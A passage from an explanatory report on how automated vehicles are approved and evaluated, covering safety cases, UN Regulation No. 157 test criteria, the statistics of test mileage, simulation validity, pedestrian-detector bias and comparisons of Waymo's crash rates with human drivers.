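| It turns only if the gap is at least 7 seconds | 50,000 simulated turns, with a sample repeated on the track to check the simulator |
| It will not have to stop for a pedestrian while it is in the oncoming lane | Track tests with adult, child and wheelchair dummies near the crossing |
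| If a sensor or computer fails during the turn, the car still clears the lane | Engineers switch off each component in turn during track tests |

A reviewer can now question each part. A thousand successes without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of about 3 in 1,000, which is far too high for a fleet that makes thousands of such turns a day. The company might answer that it has two kinds of sensor, each with a miss rate no higher than that, so both would miss the same vehicle at most 9 times in a million. That figure is valid only if the sensors fail independently, and heavy rain can impair both at once.

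The third sub-claim is needed because two safe behaviors conflict. Stopping for a pedestrian is normally right, but a car that stops halfway through the turn is in the path of oncoming traffic. The software therefore has to check the crossing before it starts the turn. Testing the two behaviors separately could miss this conflict.

The assumption about speed is the most dangerous part. Late at night, some drivers on this road do 90 km/h. If one of them is 121 meters away when the turn begins, the robotaxi cannot see the car yet, and the car will arrive in 4.8 seconds, before the robotaxi has cleared the lane. Unless the other driver brakes, they will crash. The company's claim would be false even if every test result in the table were accurate, because no test included a car going that fast.

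The company could fit sensors with a range of 175 meters, or exclude the junction from the operational design domain at night. It also needs a way to find out if the assumption is wrong. Its cars can record the speed of oncoming traffic, and the safety case can commit the company to a review if more than, say, one vehicle in 10,000 exceeds 60 km/h. In-service monitoring is most useful when it checks specific assumptions, because a crash count would reveal the mistake only after somebody had been hurt.

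### UL 4600 and the published cases

The best-known standard for writing such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists the subjects that a safety case should cover, from sensor faults to maintenance mistakes, and the company must address each one or justify leaving it out. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. Someone independent of the development team must assess the safety case. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, such as the count of speeding cars above, that show when part of the argument no longer holds.

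A list like this helps prevent omissions. It is less useful when a company covers every subject badly, because the quality of each answer is still a matter of judgment.

Companies have published outlines of their safety cases. In 2021 the truck developer Aurora released a framework that divides its main claim into five claims, including that the vehicle drives proficiently and that it is safe when something fails. In 2023 Waymo published a paper on how it builds a credible case that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. These documents describe each company's reasoning but omit the test results and assumptions for particular junctions, so an outsider could not find a mistake like the one about speeding drivers. Companies say such detail is commercially sensitive. That is partly true of software design, but it is hard to argue that the speed of other people's cars is sensitive.

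### Why not a fixed test?

A fixed test suits brakes, but city driving involves far more combinations of road, weather and human behavior than any test could cover. Developers could also prepare for a published list of scenarios, so a car could pass the test and still cope badly with other situations. Developers can instead tailor a safety case to the product, so a shuttle on a closed route and a robotaxi in a city center need different arguments. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), engineering professor Siddartha Khastgir praises the new rules for this neutrality and says they will help prevent a patchwork of national approaches.

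This is a good argument against relying on a fixed test alone, but it does not show that such a test would be useless as a minimum. Driving examiners also see only a small sample of the situations a learner will meet, and they still fail people who cannot handle an ordinary roundabout.

Critics object mainly to manufacturers' control over the evidence. Some respondents in Britain complained that the government's approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, with too little independent scrutiny, and compared it unfavorably with driver licensing and drug regulation. Of the 53 people and organizations that answered the question on checks before deployment, about 12 (23%) disagreed with the government's outline, and only some of those raised this objection. The responses are therefore weak evidence of how widely it is shared.

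The comparison with medicines is more complicated than the critics suggest, because drug companies run and pay for most trials of their own products. Patients are protected because regulators can object to a trial's design before it begins, and because the American regulator receives data on individual patients, so a company cannot easily drop those who did badly. Under the UN rules, a car manufacturer chooses its own scenarios and its own measure of success, and the authority mostly sees the evidence that the manufacturer has selected. The critics could therefore ask for early agreement on the tests and access to the raw results, as drug regulation already provides.

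### What other industries learned

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case's writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left more than 40% of the hazards open. An independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports. The review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, in a form that the people who operate the aircraft could understand and use.

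Britain's railways had a problem with who reviewed safety cases. After privatization in the 1990s, Railtrack, which owned the tracks, decided whether to accept the safety cases of train operators, who were also its customers. The Health and Safety Executive, a public regulator, took over that job after the Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 people in 1999. In 2006 Britain replaced rail safety cases with certificates that depend mainly on the company's safety management system.

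The civil aviation equivalent of a safety case is a system safety assessment. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if a new flight-control function pushed the nose down by mistake. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. In 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that the regulator never received this information, although Boeing employees acting on the regulator's behalf knew of it.

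These cases show how a false assumption gets past a review. The reviewer had not read the evidence, had a commercial interest in accepting it, or did not have the data that contradicted it. The cases are all failures, since a safety case that works does not lead to an inquiry, and they do not prove that a fixed test would have done better. The UN rules deal best with missing data, because an authority can demand its own tests and receives the car's records after approval. They do less about commercial interest. In European type approval, the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory that examines its vehicle.

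### How well the replies hold up

Industry respondents in Britain argued that the UN safety case and monitoring are enough, and that Britain should not add its own requirements. They said monitoring should check whether the claims in the safety case were right. This is a serious answer to the critics, because a regulator can disprove a written claim that a company's cars always see 120 meters ahead, but not a vague assurance of safety. But monitoring can correct a claim only after cars are on the road, and it depends on data that the company collects. Several other respondents therefore wanted independent verification of these data.

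The second reply is that officials can investigate for themselves. To do so, they need enough skilled staff and must know what to look for, and UN working papers suggest that the rules do not always help them. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in No. 185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An authority that finds such a gap must work out its own check, and another country's authority may choose a different one.

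Britain has also examined whether authorities should be able to approve an ADS separately from the car, so that a software company could sell one approved system to several carmakers. Authorities would then not have to repeat the assessment for each vehicle type. But the British paper warns that companies may withhold information and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible. A carmaker cannot make a sound safety case for its vehicle if the supplier will not explain the software.

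The safety case is harder to write for some newer systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to the decision to turn. Japan has raised concerns that such models give little insight into their decisions and make accidents hard to trace to a cause. In the example above, the company made separate claims about seeing an oncoming car and judging the gap. With a single model, there may be no separate gap judgment to test, so the company would have to rely more on how the whole car behaves over many turns. It could still write a safety case, but reviewers would have fewer chances to find a mistake before it causes a crash.

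The rules will change as authorities use them. Guidance on what evidence will satisfy each requirement could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). No. 185 should take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments on topics including safety cases, remote assistance and single-model AI. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, supports the rules but regards them as a beginning. Its advocacy director argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) that the real test will be how the cars perform in use.

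## Track tests, simulation and test mileage

Before an automated car enters service, the evidence for its safety comes from test tracks, simulators and supervised driving on public roads. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for automated lane keeping, sets exact numerical test criteria for which crashes a car must avoid.

### Which crashes a lane-keeping car must avoid

Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A typical danger on such roads is the cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. The text in United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the system to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if

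time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed. The regulation measures it when the other car's front tire is 0.3 meters past the lane marking. The first term on the right allows for hard braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take hold.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 110 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 meters per second, so the threshold is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 meters. The formula requires the system to avoid a crash if the gap is 9 meters but not if it is 8 meters, although a general clause still requires it to avoid any collision it safely can.

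The formula applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In other cases, such as when a driver cuts in and brakes, the system may fail to prevent the crash but must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it responds. The numbers were partly negotiated. Delegates were still discussing the terms of the formula in February 2020, four months before the regulation was adopted, according to GRVA's *ALKS* (2020), a record from the UN working party on automated vehicles.

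### The model driver

An annex to the regulation describes two model drivers that authorities can use to decide whether a careful human could have prevented a crash. In one model, which uses fixed delays, the driver notices a cut-in when the center of the other car is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. The total reaction time of 1.15 seconds is well below the 1.6 seconds that some British respondents said courts treat as reasonable.

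If the other car in the example above is 1.8 meters wide, in a lane 3.5 meters wide, and moving sideways at 1 meter per second, the model driver would need a gap of about 10.1 meters at the point where the regulation measures it.

| Gap at the measuring point | Model driver with the fixed delay | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | Crashes | Nothing specific |
| 9 m | Crashes | The system must avoid the crash |
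| 11 m | Avoids the crash | The system must avoid the crash |

Here the formula is slightly stricter than the model driver. If the other car drifts at half that speed, the model driver is stricter, because it has time to start braking before the measuring point and would avoid a crash even if the gap would otherwise have shrunk to about 4 meters. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the formula with a system that hits cars a careful human would have avoided, and an authority would have to rely on the general clause to object.

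The other model driver predicts the paths of both cars, braking gently for a distant risk and harder, up to 6 m/s², for an imminent one. Its reaction time is also 0.75 seconds, but it can start reacting well before the other car reaches the lane marking.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each, a slower car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the reconstruction and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

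The fixed-delay model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events where it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. Unlike people, the model cannot react faster when a situation is more urgent. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) found markedly quicker responses in the more critical of two versions of a scenario, although about a tenth of the participants crashed in that version without any noticeable reaction. The anticipating model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events and once braked for a car two lanes away.

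The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because every driver in a set of near-crashes avoided a crash and a model could at best equal them. The researchers answer that only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes, so leaving crashes out changed little. They also think their drivers, two-thirds of whom were under 35, were probably less careful than the driver the models should represent. If so, a good model should have braked somewhat earlier than these drivers did, and the fixed-delay model falls even further short than the comparison suggests. An authority that relied on that model would excuse crashes that ordinary people avoid.

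### Tests on the track and the road

Regulation No. 157 also lists the minimum tests that an approval authority must run or witness. On the track, the car must stop for a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian dummy, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and respond to vehicles that cut in, including some cases where no system could avoid a collision. It must not brake sharply for harmless objects such as a manhole lid. The authority chooses the speeds and positions, which makes it harder for a company to tune its software to a known test.

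The car then drives on public roads for at least 5 hours in heavy congestion and 10 hours in free-flowing traffic, or until it has driven for 16 hours, as long as all the mandatory situations have occurred. If certain less essential situations, such as a toll station, have not occurred by then, the manufacturer may use its own results for them. At the highest speeds the regulation allows for each kind of traffic, the car would cover less than 1,600 kilometers in 15 hours. This is enough to find a car that misreads speed limits or brakes for no reason, but the test would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 kilometers.

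### A driving exam for software

Authorities in Britain and the Netherlands have also turned to methods for judging human drivers. In the British driving test, the examiner watches the candidate and compares the driving with set competencies, according to the *Guide to assessment and marking* from DVSA, Britain's driving-test agency. The test includes about 40 minutes on the road. A candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for more than 15 minor ones.

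*Automated vehicles* explains that officials will first use the British competencies for automated vehicles to help them judge applications for driverless pilots. The driving system's capability is one of three parts of that assessment, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

For automated lane keeping, which the cut-in formula already covers, the Dutch authority is considering comparing the car's driving with several categories that draw on human driving standards. Its yardstick is a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner, which has the advantage that such people exist and assessors know how they drive. Vroegop (2024), an adviser at the authority, adds in the slides *Towards Autonomous Driving* that a car's behavior must be recognizable and predictable. A car that stops safely but for no visible reason could fail this requirement,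 because the driver behind may not expect it to stop.

A short driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume that learners already know a lot. A learner who has never seen a ball roll into the road still knows that a child may follow it. Software may handle ten junctions perfectly and fail at the eleventh because the sun is low. But examiners can test software at the same junction hundreds of times, and a pass applies to every car running the same version.

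NHTSA research suggests that a test of an automated vehicle might need many variations. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) builds test cases from the maneuver, the driving conditions, the objects the car must respond to and any failure on board. For a left turn at a junction, five kinds of road user, four types of weather, three light levels and five possible faults give 300 combinations, and varying the speeds would add more.

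*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports repeated tests of one competency, handling cut-ins. The researchers ran Autoware.Universe, a free, publicly available driving system, through 108 cut-ins, and it passed without a collision. They also rated how cautiously it drove. A measure based on time to collision rated 98 of the runs "ultra-conservative", but a measure based on the smallest gap between the cars gave only 20 that rating. The two runs that the first measure rated "aggressive" began with the cars already overlapping, so the rating mostly reflected the setup. A regulator that wants to assess caution therefore has to choose the measure carefully.

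Passing a test of one competency is also weak evidence that a system has the others. When University of Michigan researchers tested Autoware.Universe in 2025, it passed six of 14 scenarios. In simulated everyday traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

### Choosing what to simulate

A simulator can run situations that are too numerous or too dangerous for a track. For example, testing a cut-in with ten values each for the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the car cutting in takes 10,000 runs, which a computer can finish quickly. A grid like this shows where the car starts to fail, but it gives rare cases the same weight as common ones.

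Developers can instead draw situations from recorded traffic in proportion to how often they occur. Most of the runs are then uneventful, so researchers make dangerous behavior more common and correct for it afterwards. If drivers cut in sharply once per 10,000 miles and the simulator makes them do it once every 10 miles, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reported that a method of this kind made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how often people cut in sharply. If they do it twice as often in the city where the car will run, the estimated rate of those crashes is half what it should be.

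Another approach trains the simulated traffic to cause crashes. Unrestricted traffic can always cause one, for example by swerving into the car from alongside, but testers learn nothing about the software from such a crash. To separate these crashes from avoidable ones, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the anticipating model driver from Regulation No. 157, with the same reaction time and braking limits. Given the evidence that this driver brakes too early, the method may label as avoidable some crashes that no human would have avoided.

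### Whether to believe the simulator

Under Regulation No. 157, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show which situations the simulator is valid for and how well its results match physical tests. The authority may check the simulator against its own track results. Simulation cannot replace the required track and road tests. For the newer UN rules, GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets out a framework for judging a simulator's credibility.

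Small simulation errors matter most near the limit of what a car can do. In the cut-in example, the gap closes by 8.33 meters every second. If the simulated brakes respond a tenth of a second sooner than the real ones, the simulated car needs 0.83 meters less room and can avoid a crash that the real car would not. A good average match with track tests could hide this error, because the car has room to spare in most of them. The comparison should focus on runs that the car barely passed.

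Simulated human behavior is harder to check than simulated brakes. In Olleja and colleagues' reconstructions, the other car always followed its original path, whatever the model driver did. This is reasonable for a two-second cut-in. At a junction, where each driver reacts to the other, a replay with fixed paths can produce crashes that a real driver would have prevented by braking, or miss crashes that the automated car's hesitation would have caused.

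### Replaying human crashes with an automated driver

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon et al., 2021), a study by Waymo researchers, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and simulated the company's system in place of the human drivers. When the system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 and made four less severe. In the other three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

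Any system that obeys speed limits and red lights would prevent many of the 52 avoided crashes, so the 39 other cases are a better test of skill. In a 2022 follow-up, Waymo compared its system in this kind of situation with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the conflict. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system prevented 75%. The set was small, so the difference amounts to only a few crashes.

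Every case in such a set is one where a human failed, so the automated car can hardly do worse. The set leaves out situations that people handle without trouble but the software might not, such as a worker waving traffic through a closed lane. The near-crash study has the opposite bias, because its human drivers could not do worse than the models. A fair comparison needs crashes, near-crashes and ordinary driving in roughly the proportions that occur on the road. The replays are still good evidence that the system would prevent many current deaths, but they cannot show how many new ones it might cause.

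### What crash-free miles prove

Regulators also ask for test mileage, and arithmetic shows the limits of what it can prove. If crashes of a given kind happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). A crash-free record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The chance is exactly 5% when rn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is about 3/n.

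California requires 50,000 miles of driving for light vehicles at each stage of testing. A company that completes that distance without a crash has shown only that its cars crash less than once per 16,700 miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), put the rate of reported crashes for American drivers at 190 per 100 million miles, or one per 526,000 miles. A car that crashed 30 times as often as those drivers could still complete the 50,000 miles without a crash.

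The distances are far longer for deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than that. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers. Showing that the cars are 20% better would take about 11 billion miles.

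Test mileage is better at exposing common faults. The table gives the chance that a fault shows up at least once.

| The fault occurs on average once in | Chance of seeing it in 50,000 miles | Chance of seeing it in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 miles | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 50,000 miles | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 500,000 miles | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million miles | 0.05% | 0.5% |

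California's test-mileage threshold is therefore a reasonable way to screen out software that is plainly not ready, but it gives little support for claiming that a car is as safe as a human driver. Raising the threshold tenfold, as the state does for trucks, would catch more faults but would still give little evidence of whether the car causes as few deaths as a human driver.

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the software stays the same, that the test roads resemble those where the cars will carry passengers, and that nobody intervenes. A test driver who takes over may prevent a crash that the test would otherwise have revealed. In data it published in 2020, Waymo accounted for this by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. In 6.1 million miles in Arizona, its cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations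 added 29, so counting only actual contacts would have left out more than half of the total.

Part of Kalra and Paddock's conclusion no longer holds for large fleets. Waymo's cars cover about 34 million miles in California every quarter, so they could drive 275 million miles in about two years. But a company only gets a fleet of this size after a regulator has let it into service, so regulators still cannot use such mileage to decide on the first permit.

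### Better measures than miles

An alternative is to count events that are more frequent than deaths. Reported crashes are about 170 times as common, so showing that a fleet matches the human rate takes only about 1.6 million crash-free miles. Near misses are more common still. But a fleet could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still have more deadly ones. Near misses are most useful when a company says in advance which kinds of crash it expects them to predict, then checks whether they do.

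Regulators could also count encounters instead of miles. A company might drive 50,000 miles and meet only ten stopped school buses. Even if the car responds correctly to all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Requiring 300 correct responses to school buses, some of them on a track, would lower that limit to about 1%. California already requires test miles to cover the whole operational design domain, but a car can meet a condition once or twice without showing that it handles it reliably. Counting encounters would slow testing, and someone would have to keep an up-to-date list of the situations that matter.

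A third option is to accept that proof before launch is impossible and limit the damage a mistake can do. If the evidence is consistent with a rate as high as one serious crash per million miles, capping the fleet at 50 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, keeps the expected number below four a year. The regulator can lift the cap as the fleet builds up a safe record. This is more honest than treating 50,000 miles as proof of safety, though members of the public become part of the test.

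### Whether detectors miss some pedestrians more often

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of people. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested standard image detectors on pictures from American roads and found them, on average, about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. The gap remained after accounting for time of day and whether pedestrians were partly hidden.

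In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a more recent study, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 road images that they had labeled with people's apparent age, sex and skin tone. The largest difference was by age, with the proportion of children missed about 20% higher than the proportion of adults. At night the detectors also missed women and men at significantly different rates. In some driving conditions the detectors were both fairer and more accurate, so greater fairness did not always mean lower accuracy.

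These studies used single images to test detectors from published research. Most robotaxi designs combine cameras with lidar and radar, and the sensors record a pedestrian many times as the vehicle approaches, so missing a child in one frame need not mean hitting the child. The results show that a detector can have a good overall score and still perform worse on some groups, but they do not show that any fleet on the road puts children or darker-skinned people at greater risk. Companies publish very little that would let outsiders check their systems.

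The most direct check would measure how far away the car first detects different people. At 50 km/h, detecting a child 10 meters later than an adult leaves the car 0.7 seconds less to respond, about as long as the model driver in Regulation No. 157 takes to move from judging a risk to braking. Assessors could run this test on a track without knowing how the software works, which would partly address the British concern that regulators cannot check for fairness without explainability. Counting misses would take about 430 trials for each group to reliably tell a 95% detection rate from a 90% one, while a ten-meter difference in detection distance should be visible after a few dozen.

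Regulation No. 157 calls for a "pedestrian target" but does not require separate tests with child and adult dummies. This omission matters little on roads where pedestrians are banned, but it would matter much more in cities. Under the draft British principles, manufacturers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, and testing detection of children and adults separately is one of the few ways to apply that principle before anyone is hurt.

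## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Once a fleet has driven tens of millions of miles without a driver, researchers can compare its crashes per mile with the human benchmark, the rate for human drivers. Almost all such evidence concerns Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### Waymo's studies of its own fleet

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates*, in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. "Rider-only" means that the car has no human driver in it, whether it is carrying passengers or empty.

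The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They built the human benchmark from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Crash rates differ between neighborhoods, so they gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They compared several outcomes, including crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

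Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, regardless of who was at fault. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, they also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The serious-injury figure is based on only about two crashes, compared with the 12 or 13 expected of human drivers over the same distance, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

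Waymo's online safety data hub has the newest and much larger totals, covering 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026 and adding Atlanta to the original four cities.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
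| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals treat the human rate as exact. The last row is the most sensitive to missing data, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then. If three of the unknown crashes proved serious, Waymo's count would double, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

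### An independent count, worked through

Waymo's employees chose the methods behind these figures, so an outside comparison is a useful check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compares driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police records from the urban areas around the same four cities, again excluding freeways.

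The calculation has four steps:

1. Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles.
2. Human drivers had 900,509 crash involvements in 221,992 million miles, or 4.06 per million.
3. The rate ratio is 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.
4. Chance affects both counts. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/64 + 1/900,509) = 0.125. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.245, and e^0.245 is 1.28. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28 gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

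The true reduction is therefore probably between 60% and 75%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes (64), so a larger sample of human driving would hardly narrow the interval. The results for individual cities are much less certain. In San Francisco, the estimated reduction was 35%, based on 25 crashes, with an interval from about 4% to 56%. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

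This check is not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues took the mileage from Waymo's own paper, and the companies supplied the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. But Teoh and colleagues used a different benchmark and method of counting crashes, and still found a large advantage.

The interval covers only chance. If the two counts measure different things, a bigger fleet will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

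### What counts as a crash

For most of the period, companies had to report almost any contact that might have caused damage, while human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Many don't report even those. Federal estimates suggest that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with both problems by reading the companies' descriptions and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. If no two of the three agreed, all three discussed the case. They judged that 25 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes on public roads clearly met this test and another 39 might have, making the 64 used in the calculation.

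| Waymo crashes counted | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.45 | 84% higher |
| 64, including the "maybe" cases | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| 25 clear cases | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Dividing the raw reports by miles therefore makes Waymo look much worse than human drivers, an error that comes entirely from the definition.

The researchers checked their judgments against mentions of police involvement in the reports and concluded that their method probably overcounted the automated cars' crashes, but the figures don't quite support this. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they rejected, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones, or about 180 crashes across all companies, compared with the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion would give about 72 and a reduction of 64%, so the main finding still holds.

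Whether a car was towed is a poor measure of how severe a crash was. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 reported crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. A company may tow a car that can no longer drive itself even if the damage is slight.

Waymo's injury comparison raises the human crash count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the latest estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and reporting rates may differ between cities.

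### The same city, but not the same streets

The choice of roads can greatly affect the human benchmark, as in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars mostly drove in San Francisco. Waymo's own benchmark is matched to the streets its cars use. The table gives both benchmarks in injury crashes per million miles, for slightly different periods.

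| City | IIHS benchmark | IIHS benchmark raised for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

Correcting the IIHS benchmark for unreported crashes eliminates the difference between it and Waymo's benchmark in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the corrected IIHS figure, presumably because of where Waymo's cars drive. The crash rate of Waymo's cars there is 90% below Waymo's benchmark, 64% below the corrected IIHS benchmark, and 48% below the uncorrected one.

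Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, since a downtown robotaxi should not be compared with human drivers in quiet suburbs. Waymo also publishes the miles and human crash counts for small map squares, so others can check the weighting. But the 90% figure depends heavily on that weighting, and a cautious regulator would say that Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is about half the human rate or lower.

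Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Without mileage by hour, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars are worse in the dark. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents it as notable that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, despite Waymo's radar and lidar. The difference may simply reflect robotaxis driving more at night.

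The comparisons also leave out freeways, so Waymo's safety record provides no evidence about the kind of driving that California stopped in November 2026.

### Fault and empty seats

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but mixes crashes its car caused with crashes it could hardly have avoided. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's car hit the vehicle ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times.

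Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. The second result is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis brake so oddly that other drivers run into them.

Jang's study of rear-end crashes used no mileage data, so it could include every American company. Among human drivers, each two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious crashes, the ratio was 0.12, meaning they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Unusual braking could lower this ratio by causing more vehicles to hit driverless cars from behind, but Jang found no sign of that in the data.

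Companies' crash descriptions can also make fault look clearer than it is. Jang had an AI model classify crashes from these written narratives. Recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang therefore based the 0.12 figure on the contact points, which the companies also supply but which leave less room for interpretation. Teoh and colleagues relied on the narratives, so their finding about fault is weaker than their finding about how often crashes happen.

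About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which complicates the injury comparison because an empty car cannot have an injured occupant. In Jang's sample, 66% of the human drivers' crashes involved an injury, against 28% of the driverless cars' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbag comparison, which does not depend on anyone being inside, shows nearly the same reduction. This is a good defense of its main finding, because the airbag reduction would be much smaller if empty cars accounted for most of the benefit.

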